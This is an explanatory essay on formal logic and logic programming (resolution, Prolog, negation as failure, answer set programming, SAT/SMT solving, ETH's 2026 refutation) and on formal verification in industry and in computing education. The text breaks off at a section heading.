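# Formal logic and logic programming in building reliable AI systems and in the teaching of AI

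## The basics of logic, logic programming and automated reasoning

Formal logic is the study of which conclusions follow from which premises, whatever the premises are about. A system of formal logic has an artificial language with an exact grammar, a definition of when each sentence in that language is true, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. Because all of this is exact, a computer can apply it. Engineers use logic to state what hardware or software must do and to prove that it does so. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have used it since the 1960s to represent facts and draw conclusions from them.

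Developers build most of today's prominent AI systems by fitting them to large bodies of data, and nobody writes down the rules the systems use to reach an answer. Specialists disagree about what role this leaves for logic. Some believe that reliable AI depends on logical proof and that every computing graduate should learn it. Others believe that learning from data has displaced hand-written logic, and a third group wants to combine the two. The logical tools in question are fairly few, and most can be shown in examples of a few lines.

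### Propositional logic and entailment

Propositional logic uses letters for statements that are either true or false, and joins them with "not", "and", "or" and "if ... then". Take a computer system that handles login requests, and let the letters stand for these statements about any one request:

- p: the request comes from inside the office
- q: the system asks for a password
- r: the system writes an entry in its log

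Suppose the designers guarantee that every request comes from inside the office or triggers a password prompt (p or q). They also guarantee that office requests trigger a password prompt (if p then q) and that every password prompt produces a log entry (if q then r). A conditional such as "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so it means the same as "(not p) or q".

The letter r stands for the statement that the system logs every request, and p and q stand for two other statements. A truth table lists all eight combinations of true and false for the three letters. The premises, which are the system's guarantees, are all true in only two of these combinations. In both, q and r are true, while p is true in one and false in the other. Since r is true wherever all the premises are true, the premises *entail* r. Entailment covers every case the premises allow, including cases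 that never come up in testing.

A formula is *satisfiable* if at least one combination of truth values makes it true. The premises entail r exactly when the premises together with "not r" are unsatisfiable, because then no combination makes the premises true and r false. A program that tests satisfiability can therefore also prove theorems, and most of automated reasoning uses this fact.

### Predicate logic, soundness and completeness

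Propositional logic treats each statement as a single unit, so describing who may read which document in a company would require a separate letter for each statement about a particular person, team or document. Predicate logic, also called first-order logic, represents the parts of a statement. It has names for things (ana, ledger), predicates for properties and relations (member, owns), function symbols that build new names from old ones (manager_of(ana)), variables, and the quantifiers "for every" and "there is". One sentence can therefore cover a company of any size: for every user U, team T and document D, if U is a member of T and T owns D, then U may read D.

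Because variables can range over infinitely many things, truth tables no longer work. The alternative is proof, which derives conclusions using rules that depend only on the form of sentences. A proof system is *sound* if it derives only what the premises entail, and *complete* if it can derive everything they entail. A rule that concludes p from "if p then q" and q is unsound, because q may be true when p is false. Unsoundness is usually the worse fault, since an unsound system can derive falsehoods from true premises, while an incomplete one only fails to derive some truths.

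First-order logic has proof systems that are both sound and complete. A complete proof procedure will eventually find a proof of any conclusion that follows from the premises, but it may run forever if the conclusion does not follow. There is no general way to tell whether a procedure that is still running will eventually find a proof.

### Resolution and unification

In 1965, Robinson's *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* introduced resolution, the proof rule behind most of logic programming. Logicians had traditionally kept each step of a proof small enough for a person to grasp at once. Robinson argued that this custom had little point when a machine carries out the steps, and that a rule need only be sound and mechanically checkable.

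Resolution works on *clauses*, which are sets of literals joined by "or". A literal is a basic statement or its negation. When one clause contains a literal and another contains its negation, the rule combines the remaining literals into a new clause. For example, it produces q from (p or q) and (not p or q), then r from q and (not q or r). To prove r from these premises, we add its negation, "not r". Resolving r with "not r" gives the empty clause, which cannot be true. The premises and "not r" therefore cannot all be true, so r follows from the premises. Robinson showed that this single rule is complete for first-order logic when used to refute the negation of a conclusion.

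For clauses with variables, resolution needs *unification*, which means finding values for variables that make two expressions identical. For example, member(U, T) and member(ana, audit) unify with U = ana and T = audit, but member(ben, T) and member(ana, audit) do not unify because ben and ana are different names. Earlier provers instead replaced variables with every available name and then tested the resulting variable-free clauses. Robinson noted that for some quite simple problems this produced sets far too large to handle. With 1,000 users, 50 teams and 10,000 documents, the document rule has 500 million variable-free instances, but a proof that Ana may read the ledger needs only one of them. Unification avoids generating them all by finding the values during the proof.

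### Horn clauses and Kowalski's procedural reading

In the late 1960s, Cordell Green used resolution to answer questions, form plans and construct programs. Kowalski (1988), in *The Early Years of Logic Programming*, recalls that the resolution systems of the time were redundant and combinatorially explosive, and that early enthusiasm gave way to a "massive backlash". Many North American researchers began writing knowledge as problem-specific procedures.

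Robert Kowalski responded by showing that a suitable piece of logic is already a set of procedures. A *Horn clause* has at most one literal without a negation, so it can take the form "A if B and C". Read declaratively, it states that A is true whenever B and C are. Read procedurally, it is an instruction to show A by showing B and then C. Kowalski published the procedural reading in 1974. It grew out of work with Alain Colmerauer's group in Marseille, where Colmerauer and Philippe Roussel had built the first version of the language Prolog in 1972. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022) traces Prolog's basic mechanism to Robinson's principle and Kowalski's procedural reading.

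The company's document rule makes a complete Prolog program:

```
member(ana, audit).
owns(audit, ledger).
may_read(U, D) :- member(U, T), owns(T, D).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". Words that start with a capital letter are variables, and lower-case words are names. The first two lines are facts, and the last is a rule. To find out whether Ana may read the ledger, a user types the query `may_read(ana, ledger)`, and Prolog proceeds as follows.

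1. It looks for a fact or rule whose left side unifies with the query. The left side of the rule does, with U = ana and D = ledger. Prolog replaces the query with two subgoals, `member(ana, T)` and `owns(T, ledger)`.
2. It takes the leftmost subgoal. `member(ana, T)` unifies with the fact `member(ana, audit)`, so T = audit.
3. The remaining subgoal is now `owns(audit, ledger)`, which matches a fact. No subgoals remain, and Prolog answers yes.

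Each of these steps is a resolution step. The proof starts from the denial of the query, "Ana may not read the ledger", and reaches the empty clause when no subgoals are left.

Prolog did not backtrack in this trace because no subgoal failed. Suppose Ana also belongs to the payroll team, and the fact `member(ana, payroll)` is at the top of the program. Prolog tries facts and rules from top to bottom, so it now sets T = payroll first. The subgoal `owns(payroll, ledger)` matches nothing, so it fails. Prolog returns to its most recent choice, discards the value payroll, and tries the next matching fact, which gives T = audit and the same yes as before.

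The program also answers questions its author may not have had in mind. The query `may_read(Who, ledger)` returns Who = ana, and `may_read(ana, What)` returns What = ledger. *Simply Logical* (Flach and Sokol, 2022) describes the free online edition of a 1994 textbook, where readers can run such programs in a web browser.

Prolog's search is simple and fast, but it sacrifices completeness. Suppose the company lets deputies read whatever the people they stand in for may read, and the programmer adds the fact `deputy(carl, ana)` and this rule:

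```
may_read(U, D) :- may_read(V, D), deputy(U, V).
```

The rule states the policy correctly, but the query `may_read(ben, ledger)` now never finishes. To find out whether Ben may read the ledger, Prolog looks for someone who may, finds that Ben is not that person's deputy, and uses the deputy rule again to look for another reader, without end. Swapping the two conditions on the right of the rule fixes this, because `deputy(ben, V)` fails at once. The two versions behave differently even though their logic is the same. Kowalski expressed this as a pseudo-equation, Algorithm = Logic + Control. Kowalski admits to having found Prolog's incomplete search hard to accept at first, and came to appreciate its balance between a primitive theorem prover and a high-level programming language only around 1976. Several modern Prolog systems avoid many such loops through *tabling*, which stores earlier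 results and delays rules that call themselves.

### What "no" means

In the original three-line program, the query `may_read(ben, ledger)` gets the answer no. The rule unifies with the query and produces the subgoal `member(ben, T)`. No fact matches this subgoal and there are no alternatives left to try, so the query fails.

This "no" is stronger than anything the program entails. The facts entail neither that Ben may read the ledger nor that he may not. Ben might belong to the audit team without anyone having recorded it, and every line of the program would still be true. Prolog treats whatever it cannot prove as false. This relies on the *closed-world assumption*, which Raymond Reiter formalized in 1978, that the program contains everything relevant that is true. Prolog applies the assumption through *negation as failure*. The query `\+ may_read(ben, ledger)`, where `\+` stands for "not",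 succeeds because every attempt to prove `may_read(ben, ledger)` fails.

Keith Clark showed, also in 1978, that this device has a sound logical basis. He read each "if" as "if and only if". The fact about Ana then becomes a full definition: someone is a member of a team if and only if that person is Ana and the team is audit. Assuming different names refer to different things, it now follows that Ben is not a member and may not read the ledger.

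Conclusions drawn from missing facts are provisional. Adding the fact `member(ben, audit)` changes the answer from no to yes, whereas in classical logic a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. Treating missing facts as false suits a staff list that the company keeps complete and where a missing entry should mean no access. It suits a medical record badly, because a patient whose file mentions no allergy may still have one. Negated queries that contain variables can also give unexpected results. Someone might type `\+ may_read(X, ledger)` to find a person without access, but the query fails because Ana has access. An early remedy by Verónica Dahl was to delay a negated goal until all its variables have values.

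### Datalog and answer set programming

Prolog has two close relatives. The first, *Datalog*, is the part of Prolog without function symbols. Its rules can use names such as ana and ledger but cannot build new ones such as manager_of(manager_of(ana)). Only finitely many facts are then possible, so an engine that works forward from the known facts must eventually run out of new ones. Körner and colleagues describe Datalog as an extension of relational databases that allows recursion, and list program analysis and security among its uses. The document program above is a Datalog program, and a Datalog engine that works forward would handle the troublesome deputy rule in either order.

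*Answer set programming* is used for search problems such as timetabling, which may have many solutions or none. *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs* (2024) explains that a program describes a family of "stable models", each of which encodes one solution. A stable model, or answer set, is roughly a set of statements that satisfies all the rules and in which every statement has a non-circular justification. The rules "p if not q" and "q if not p" have two answer sets, one containing only p and the other only q. Prolog, given the same rules and asked for p, would keep calling the two rules in turn and never reach an answer.

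Programmers usually write such programs by generating candidates and then eliminating the bad ones. Suppose the ledger needs exactly one reviewer, and authors may not review their own work:

```
wrote(ana, ledger).
1 { reviews(ana, ledger); reviews(ben, ledger) } 1.
:- reviews(U, D), wrote(U, D).
```

The middle line is a choice rule, which on its own allows two answer sets, one for each reviewer. The last line is a constraint because it has nothing to the left of `:-`. It rules out any answer set in which someone reviews a document they wrote, which leaves only the one in which Ben is the reviewer.

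*Temporal Phylogenetic Networks and Logic Programming* points out that a Prolog system takes a program and a query, while an answer set solver takes only a program. The solver typically replaces the variables with all the names that fit and then searches with techniques from propositional logic. *On the Expressibility of Stable Logic Programming* adds that answer set programs always terminate and that the order of their clauses does not affect the result. However, answer set programming is less general than Prolog because it is a notation for search problems, not a full programming language.

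### SAT and SMT solvers

Many problems can be translated into propositional logic and then need no rules with variables. A *SAT solver* takes a propositional formula, normally a list of clauses, and looks for truth values that satisfy it. If none exist, it reports that the formula is unsatisfiable.

The login example shows the basic move. The premises are (p or q), (not p or q) and (not q or r), and the aim is to prove r. Add the clause "not r" and follow the consequences:

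- "Not r" makes r false. The clause (not q or r) can then be true only if q is false.
- With q false, the clause (p or q) forces p to be true.
- With q false, the clause (not p or q) forces p to be false.

No value for p works, so the four clauses are unsatisfiable and the premises entail r. This reasoning uses *unit propagation*, the rule that when all but one of the literals in a clause are false, the remaining literal must be true.

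Propagation sometimes has nothing to start from, as with the clauses (p or q), (p or not q), (not p or q) and (not p or not q). The DPLL procedure, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, then picks a variable and tries a value. With p true, propagation makes q both true and false. The procedure backs up and tries p false, reaches the same contradiction, and concludes that the formula is unsatisfiable. Davis (2022), in *My Experience Teaching Logic in Undergraduate AI at NYU*, reports that practically all students in an introductory AI course master this method, and that their programming assignment is to write a DPLL solver and translate small planning puzzles into clauses for it.

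Modern solvers add *conflict-driven clause learning*, or CDCL. After each contradiction, the solver works out which choices caused it and stores a new clause that forbids that combination. In the example above, assuming that p is true leads to a contradiction, so the solver stores the clause (not p) and does not try that value again. On large formulas, a single stored clause can rule out many later dead ends.

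An *SMT* (satisfiability modulo theories) solver allows clauses to contain statements about numbers, arrays and other kinds of data as well as plain letters. Suppose x and y are whole numbers, and we want to know whether x > 5, y < 6, and (x < 3 or y = x + 1) can all hold together. The SAT part of the solver treats each comparison as a letter and might begin by making x < 3 true. A separate arithmetic procedure finds that this conflicts with x > 5. The SAT part records the conflict and tries y = x + 1 instead. The arithmetic procedure then finds that y must be at least 7, which conflicts with y < 6. No options remain, so the conditions are unsatisfiable. Because programs are full of numbers and arrays, program verification relies on SMT solvers for much of its routine work.

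### How hard satisfiability is

A formula with n variables has $2^n$ combinations of truth values, and exhaustive search may have to try them all. At 100 variables that is about $10^{30}$. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (John Cook, 2026) cites a 1985 branching method that solves 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem with at most three literals per clause, in time proportional to $\varphi^n$, where $\varphi \approx 1.618$ is the golden ratio. At 100 variables this is still about $8 \times 10^{20}$ steps.

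P versus NP is one form of the question of whether any method can avoid exponential growth altogether. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would provide one for every problem in NP, but nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists.

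In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). According to ETH there is some constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ in the worst case. Researchers used it for years as the starting point for proofs that other problems are hard. It is false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a refutation in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow set out the result two days later in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a long-running research blog. For clauses of any fixed maximum length, the algorithm's running time is at most $2^{f(n)}$ multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the formula. Here n is again the number of variables, and for some constant $C$

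$$f(n) = C \cdot \frac{\log\log n}{(\log n)^{1/2}} \cdot n.$$

The exponent $f(n)$ grows more slowly than $n$, so for any positive constant $c$ it falls below $cn$ once $n is large enough. This contradicts ETH, although the running time is still far from polynomial. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found a similar algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both companies supplied machine-checked proofs. By late November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had posted an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof, which Cook describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

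The claim that satisfiability needs exponential time was only a conjecture, and for 3-SAT it has turned out to be wrong. The hardness results that relied on ETH have lost their support, though some of them may still be true. The algorithm gives no new result for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

Everyday SAT solving has not changed. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's paper that the version of the algorithm with the best bound is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in any computer's memory. Researchers have discussed whether some variant could help in practice, and Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that it will never beat CDCL.

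### Specifications, model checkers and proof assistants

A *specification* states in a formal language what a system must or must not do. The rule "No one reads a document unless they belong to a team that owns it" becomes a specification once someone writes it in predicate logic. *Model checking* explores every reachable state of a system's model to determine whether a property can fail.

A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), is software in which people or AI systems write proofs while a small trusted program checks every step. Even obvious steps must be proved. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of a short textbook proof that relies on a computer being able to carry out a few simple operations on strings of bits in polynomial time. Fortnow had not thought this worth mentioning on paper, but it is very complicated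 to prove in Lean. AI systems now do much of this work, and before the post appeared OpenAI had published a Lean proof of a theorem that Fortnow had listed as lacking one.

The checker confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement expresses what its authors meant. Szeider checked this for OpenAI's refutation and found the Lean statement correct, though its bound is slightly weaker than the one in the paper.

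### Written rules and fitted behaviour

The rule for `may_read` is one line long. An auditor can read it, compare it with company policy, and prove that nobody outside the owning team gets access. The web tutorial *Artificial Intelligence with Prolog* says the main strength of the symbolic approach is that its rules are explicit, so people can check whether they are complete and express what was intended. The weakness it describes is that some rules are too hard to write down, such as one for deciding whether a photograph contains a painting of a flower.

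Systems fitted to data can handle the photograph. Developers supply examples, and training adjusts the numbers inside the system until its outputs match the examples. According to the tutorial, the drawbacks are that no one can reason explicitly about the resulting rules any more, and that changing a single pixel may make a system classify a penguin as a car.

Suppose the company replaced its rule with a model trained on two years of access records. The model might agree with the old rule on every request in those records, and it might better handle untidy cases, such as an employee who has changed teams but still has work to hand over. But an auditor who wanted to know whether the model could ever give an outsider access to the ledger would have no written rule to check. The auditor could test the model on a large number of requests or try to prove mathematically how it behaves.

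## The view that reliable systems need proof and that every graduate should learn it

Testing a system shows only how it behaves on the inputs tested. Specialists in *formal methods*, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying computer systems, argue that this is not enough for software that people depend on, because only a proof can rule out a fault on every input. They point to firms that already rely on such proofs. They conclude that every computing graduate should learn to reason about correctness, much as civil engineers learn about stress in materials.

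### What testing leaves out

*On Formal Methods Thinking in Computer Science Education* (Dongol, Dubois and colleagues, 2024) describes three problems with testing. A tester may not know the right answer, perhaps because the program was written to find it. Nobody can try every input, so untried inputs may still cause errors. And testing searches for bugs, which is a different task from showing that a program has none. Dongol and colleagues still want programmers to test everything, partly because people also make mistakes in proofs and specifications.

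An error can go unnoticed for years if nobody tries the case that triggers it. This happened with a Java library's version of binary search, an algorithm that finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range where the value could be. On very large arrays, an index it calculated could exceed the largest value its integers could hold. Valmari and Halttunen recount in *How Important are Formal Methods and Formal Logic for Software Engineering Education?* that the error went unnoticed for about nine years, until computers had enough memory for arrays of that size.

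### Proving a loop correct

The basic notation for proofs about programs is the *Hoare triple*, `{Q} S {R}`, named after the computer scientist Tony Hoare. S is a program, Q is its *precondition* and R is its *postcondition*. The triple means that if Q holds when S starts, and S finishes, then R holds at the end. For example, `{x > 0} x := x + 1 {x > 1}` is true for whole numbers, where `:=` stores a new value in x. The triple `{x > 0} x := x - 1 {x > 0}` is false, because if x starts at 1, it ends at 0.

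Ter Beek, Broy and Dongol (2024), in *The Role of Formal Methods in Computer Science Education*, illustrate such a proof with a program that computes factorials. The factorial of x, or x!, is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to x, and 0! is 1. Their example uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny program of this kind looks like this:

```
function Fact(n: int): int
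  requires n >= 0
{ if n == 0 then 1 else n * Fact(n - 1) }

method Factorial(x: int) returns (r: int)
  requires x >= 0
  ensures r == Fact(x)
{
  var i := 0;
  r := 1;
  while i < x
    invariant 0 <= i <= x && r == Fact(i)
  {
    i := i + 1;
    r := r * i;
  }
}
```

The function at the top defines factorial. In the method below it, `requires` gives the precondition and `ensures` the postcondition. The loop counts i up to x and keeps the product so far in r. With x = 4, r takes the values 1, 1, 2, 6 and 24.

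The loop runs x times and x can be any whole number from 0 up, so checking individual runs would never end. The proof instead uses a *loop invariant*, a statement that holds every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is that i lies between 0 and x and that r = i!. The argument has three steps:

1. **The invariant holds at the start.** At that point i = 0 and r = 1, and 0! = 1. The precondition guarantees that x is at least 0.
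2. **Each pass preserves it.** Suppose r = i! and i < x. The pass raises i by one and multiplies r by the new i, which turns i! into (i + 1)!. Since i was less than x, the new i is at most x.
3. **It gives the result at exit.** The loop stops only when i is no longer less than x. The invariant says that i is at most x, so i = x and therefore r = x!.

These few lines cover every x, but they don't show that the loop stops, because a Hoare triple applies only to the result of a program that finishes. The loop does stop, because x − i falls by one on each pass and never drops below zero.

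The programmer supplies the code, the definition of factorial, the precondition, the postcondition and the invariant. Dafny then works out what must hold between one line and the next, turns the three steps into formulas, and passes them to an SMT solver. It also checks that the loop ends. The invariant is the hard part to automate. Broy, Brucker and colleagues wrote in *Does Every Computer Scientist Need to Know Formal Methods?* (2024) that no fully automatic method can produce invariants in general and that finding them takes human creativity, though AI systems now write many proofs.

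A proof can fail even when the program is correct. If the programmer leaves "i is at most x" out of the invariant, the code still computes factorials correctly. But Dafny can then prove only that i is at least x when the loop exits, which is not enough to show that r = x!, so it rejects the program until someone strengthens the invariant.

A successful proof in Dafny does not cover a line-by-line translation of the program into Java. Dafny's integers can grow without bound, but 13! is already larger than 2,147,483,647, the largest value an ordinary Java integer can hold. To cover the translation, the programmer would have to use a bounded number type in Dafny and restrict x accordingly.

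### Checking every order of events

Some faults appear only when several programs run at once. Model checkers are good at finding them. Suppose two processes, A and B, share a file that only one of them may edit at a time. A shared variable, the lock, is either free or taken, and each process repeats these steps:

1. Check whether the lock is free, and keep checking until it is.
2. Set the lock to taken.
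3. Edit the file.
4. Set the lock to free.

This usually works, but it fails if the steps fall in the following order:

| Moment | Process A | Process B | Lock afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | checks the lock and finds it free | | free |
| 2 | | checks the lock and finds it free | free |
| 3 | sets the lock and starts editing | | taken |
| 4 | | sets the lock and starts editing | taken |

Both processes are now editing the file, because B relied on a check that was out of date.

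In a model of this system, each process is checking the lock, about to set it, or editing. The lock has two possible values, so there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. A model checker starts with both processes checking and the lock free, and follows every possible next step. Within four steps it reaches a state in which both are editing, and it prints the path that led there, called a *counterexample*. Ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues stress in *Formal Methods in Industry* how useful counterexamples are for debugging.

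The usual fix is a processor instruction that checks and sets the lock in one uninterruptible step. The corrected model has only three reachable states: neither process is editing, A is editing, or B is editing. By visiting all three, the checker proves that the two processes never edit at the same time.

Testing could easily miss the original fault, since the gap between checking and setting may last only billionths of a second. Engineers at Amazon met many such faults. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015) report in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* that subtle bugs survived design reviews, code reviews and stress tests. They attribute this partly to people misjudging how often "extremely rare" combinations of events occur in a system that handles millions of requests per second.

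One difficulty with model checking is *state explosion*. Twenty processes sharing the lock would have about seven billion combinations of states, and a realistic model may not fit in a computer's memory. Some checkers use logical formulas to describe large sets of states instead of listing each state. Users also have to leave irrelevant detail out of the model while keeping everything that matters. Valmari and Halttunen describe an example from the website of a widely used model checker, in which two processes had to take turns as they do here. The model did not properly capture which events must eventually happen, so the checker did not detect a change that badly broke the system.

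### The industrial record

The most detailed recent case is the authorization engine at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The engine decides whether to allow each request to an AWS service, much as the `may_read` rule does for one company's documents. In *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues report that more than 200 services use the engine and call it over a billion times per second. Customers write policies that allow or deny particular actions, and a request succeeds if at least one policy allows it and none denies it. By 2019 the engineers found it increasingly hard to be sure that a change to the old Java engine would not alter decisions for existing customers.

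The team spent four years building a replacement engine in Dafny. They first wrote a specification of how the old engine behaved and proved 52 statements about it, including that an explicit denial always overrides a permission. They then wrote a fast implementation and proved that it gives the same answer as the specification on every input. For example, one part of the engine decides whether a file name matches a pattern such as `photo-*.jpg`. The specification of matching is short and easy to check by eye, but running it can take time that grows exponentially with the length of the text. The implementation needs at most quadratic time, and about half of its 220 lines exist only for the proof. The team also built a compiler that translated the Dafny code into readable Java.

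AWS deployed the new engine in 2024 without incident, and it makes decisions three times as fast as the old one. But the team had to write about 13,100 lines of specifications, proofs and descriptions of Java libraries for 2,751 lines of implementation. Small, unrelated changes often broke existing proofs, which delayed deployments by up to 14 days until the team restructured the most fragile proofs.

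The proofs also depended on a specification that was wrong in places. When the team ran the new engine alongside the old one on live requests, they found seven kinds of mismatch, all because the specification misdescribed the old engine. For example, it ignored milliseconds in dates. The final version agreed with the old engine on $10^{15}$ requests before the switch. The smooth launch was therefore due to both proof and testing. The speed-up was measured against an engine more than ten years old, so an unverified rewrite might have been faster too. The clearest benefit of proof is that the team kept optimizing the code during these trials and never saw an optimization change a decision.

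Amazon's storage service, S3, is a second example. Until late 2020, someone who read a file just after another user had changed it could occasionally get the old version. Amazon wanted every read to return the latest version, without slowing the service. All Things Distributed's *Diving Deep on S3 Consistency* (2021), a post by Amazon's chief technology officer Werner Vogels, explains that ordinary testing was not enough at this scale. S3 handled tens of millions of requests per second. At ten million, a one-in-a-billion event would happen more than 800 times a day. The team proved the new algorithm correct, model-checked the design, and extended the model checking to the running code. Vogels says verification took more work than implementation.

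Amazon's engineers name different tools for this project. Ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues credit Dafny. Brooker and Desai, in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, credit P, a language for describing a system as state machines that send each other messages. They say it removed several design bugs early. The accounts are compatible, since Vogels mentions both proofs and model checking. Brooker and Desai add that verification lets cautious engineers try bolder designs. Modelling helped one team cut the network delay for committing a database transaction from two round trips to one and a half. Another team proved the correctness of changes that raised the throughput of a widely used encryption method by up to 94% on one of Amazon's processors.

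Ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues collect examples from other industries:

- **Chip-making machines.** ASML builds the machines that print microchips. Its engineers describe a machine's behaviour as communicating state machines, some with billions of states. They model-check these for faults such as components that wait for each other forever, and generate code from the checked models. Verifying every desired property is still infeasible, so ASML also monitors the software during testing.
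- **Railways.** Engineers used the B method, in which they refine a specification step by step into code and prove each step, for Line 14 of the Paris Metro and for the train protection system on the city's RER Line A. The European standard EN 50128 highly recommends formal methods for railway software at the two strictest safety levels.
- **Avionics.** Certification standards for aircraft software, such as DO-178C and DO-333, provide for formal methods. Engineers have model-checked the collision-avoidance system that commercial aircraft carry.

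Much of this evidence comes from the firms themselves or from advocates of formal methods. The paper on the authorization engine was written entirely by people then working at Amazon, and employees of AWS and ASML helped write *Formal Methods in Industry*. Ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that most evidence of benefits is qualitative. They know of only one cost-benefit analysis, on railways, that covers both financial and wider economic effects. They also cite a survey in which 58.5% of 130 experts said that formal methods pay off in the medium and long term, but the respondents were experts in formal methods. These successes show that well-resourced teams can verify large, important systems and consider the effort worthwhile, but not how often such projects fail or whether a typical firm would gain from one.

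### The case for teaching every student

Three white papers by 35 authors argue for teaching formal methods, each answering a question from the people who write the curriculum guidelines of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The three are *Formal Methods in Industry*, one paper led by Broy and one led by Dongol. Ter Beek, Broy and Dongol, who summarize all three, want the guidelines to make formal methods a separate subject area and want every computer science graduate to learn the basics. They also contrast verified software with the growing amount of code that generative AI produces, because statistical methods cannot give hard guarantees of correctness. Some researchers go further and propose AI systems whose own safety is proven.

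Ter Beek, Broy and Dongol draw their main analogy with structural engineering. Nobody may help design a bridge without understanding the relevant mathematics, and they think the same should apply to people who write software that controls machinery or energy supplies. They accept that much software needs no formal development, just as structural engineers do not apply their most rigorous techniques to every job. Broy and colleagues make a similar comparison with databases, arguing that all graduates should know how computers store and manage data, even though many will never work with a database.

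Rance Cleaveland, a co-author of *Formal Methods in Industry* who died before its publication, thought the case for teaching formal methods did not depend on how many firms use them. Universities teach functional programming and computer architecture, which Cleaveland thought lacked broad industrial relevance, because people agree that these subjects make students better computer scientists. Even if formal methods were useful only for safety-critical systems, Cleaveland argued, students who learned them would think about correctness while building any system.

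Dongol and colleagues say every student should learn "formal methods thinking", which they divide into three levels. They illustrate it with a program that swaps the values of x and y, initially m and n, without using a third variable.

```
x := x + y;   // x is now m + n, and y is still n
y := x - y;   // y is now m, because (m + n) - n = m
x := x - y;   // x is now n, because (m + n) - m = n
```

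At **Level 1**, students write comments like these, which say in ordinary language what is true at each point in the code. A comment such as "subtract y from x" would add nothing, because it only restates what the code does.

**Level 2** replaces the words with logic and arithmetic. After the second line, a student might write `assert x == m + n && y == m`, where `&&` means "and". The computer can check this assertion whenever the program runs, but only for the values in that run.

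At **Level 3**, a tool such as Dafny, a model checker or a proof assistant verifies the program for all values. Dafny proves the swap correct given only the starting values and the desired result.

Dongol and colleagues say that Levels 1 and 2 need no extra teaching hours. Lecturers already explain what an assignment or a loop does, and could use the same time to explain what it makes true. Most students already meet predicate logic in a first-year mathematics course, and Level 2 would give them a reason to use it. Level 3 would remain a specialist subject, mostly for later years. Dongol and colleagues base their claim about hours on how lectures could work, and give no measurements of teaching time. They also acknowledge that most lecturers never learned this approach and would need training.

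Dongol and colleagues use binary search as evidence that students need to learn proof. In 1986 Jon Bentley reported setting it as an exercise for more than 100 professional programmers, about 90% of whom found bugs in their own code. Decades later, the University of New South Wales gave students a partly written version with blanks to fill in, and only about 10% completed it correctly. The missing idea is an invariant that students can write in plain words: everything to the left of the remaining range is smaller than the target, and everything to the right is at least as large. These results show that the task is hard, but not how much learning about invariants helps, because Dongol and colleagues don't compare students who had learned the approach with students who hadn't.

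Practitioners give the campaign some support. Brooker and Desai complain that universities rarely teach even basic formal reasoning, and that graduates of top institutions therefore struggle with the tools AWS uses. Petre (2026), in *FM4All FME Guidelines for Teaching Formal Methods*, estimates that fewer than 300,000 of the world's more than 30 million software engineers can apply formal methods, but gives no source for the 300,000 figure. Petre leads a group that is drafting the proposed subject area and plans to collect comments on it until early 2028.

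The industrial evidence does not match this teaching proposal, because the projects at Amazon, at ASML and on the railways used Level 3 tools, while the claim about teaching hours covers only Levels 1 and 2. A student who can write good comments about a loop would still have much to learn before verifying an authorization engine. Ter Beek, Broy and Dongol reply that early exposure prepares interested students for optional courses at Level 3. That would help firms find specialists, but it is a weaker reason to make every student learn the subject than the claim that it makes all programmers better.

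### Bridges, phones and patches

Valmari and Halttunen think the engineering analogy leaves out an important difference, which is that software is cheaper to repair after release. Recalling tens of millions of vehicles to replace dangerous airbags costs far more than sending an update to tens of millions of phones. Software firms therefore have less reason to prove their products correct beforehand. Valmari and Halttunen add that formal methods have been more successful in hardware than in software.

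*Formal Methods in Industry* supports the same point with evidence from chip design. Chip makers can rarely repair a circuit after shipping it, and one design error in an Intel chipset cost an estimated $700 million. By a fair estimate, testing and formal verification take more than half the effort of designing a modern circuit, a much larger share than is usual in software.

Easy patches help less when the damage happens before the patch arrives. An update cannot undo a train collision or take back confidential files that an authorization engine has released to the wrong person. AWS could have patched its engine at any time but still spent four years verifying a new one, because a single mistake could have affected a huge number of customers at once. The objection is therefore strongest for ordinary applications, where an error causes inconvenience and a fix can follow within days. Most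 programmers probably work on such software, which weakens the argument that all of them need the equivalent of a bridge designer's training.

In 2025, before AI systems took over much of the work of writing proofs, Valmari and Halttunen concluded that formal methods remained too expensive for anything but specialized uses. On basic teaching, their view is close to that of the people they criticize. They suggest that universities might give more attention to less formal uses of the same ideas, such as writing loop invariants as assertions that the computer checks while the program runs. Dongol and colleagues call this Level 2.

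## The view that learning from data has replaced hand-written logic

Programmers can specify exactly what a binary search, a file lock or an authorization engine should do, but much of what people want from AI, such as recognizing a face or translating a letter, is harder to specify. Researchers spent about three decades trying to build such abilities from hand-written rules, and then systems fitted to data overtook the rule-based ones. Many AI researchers conclude that hand-written logic belongs to the history of their field, and some want university courses to reflect this.

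### McCarthy's advice taker

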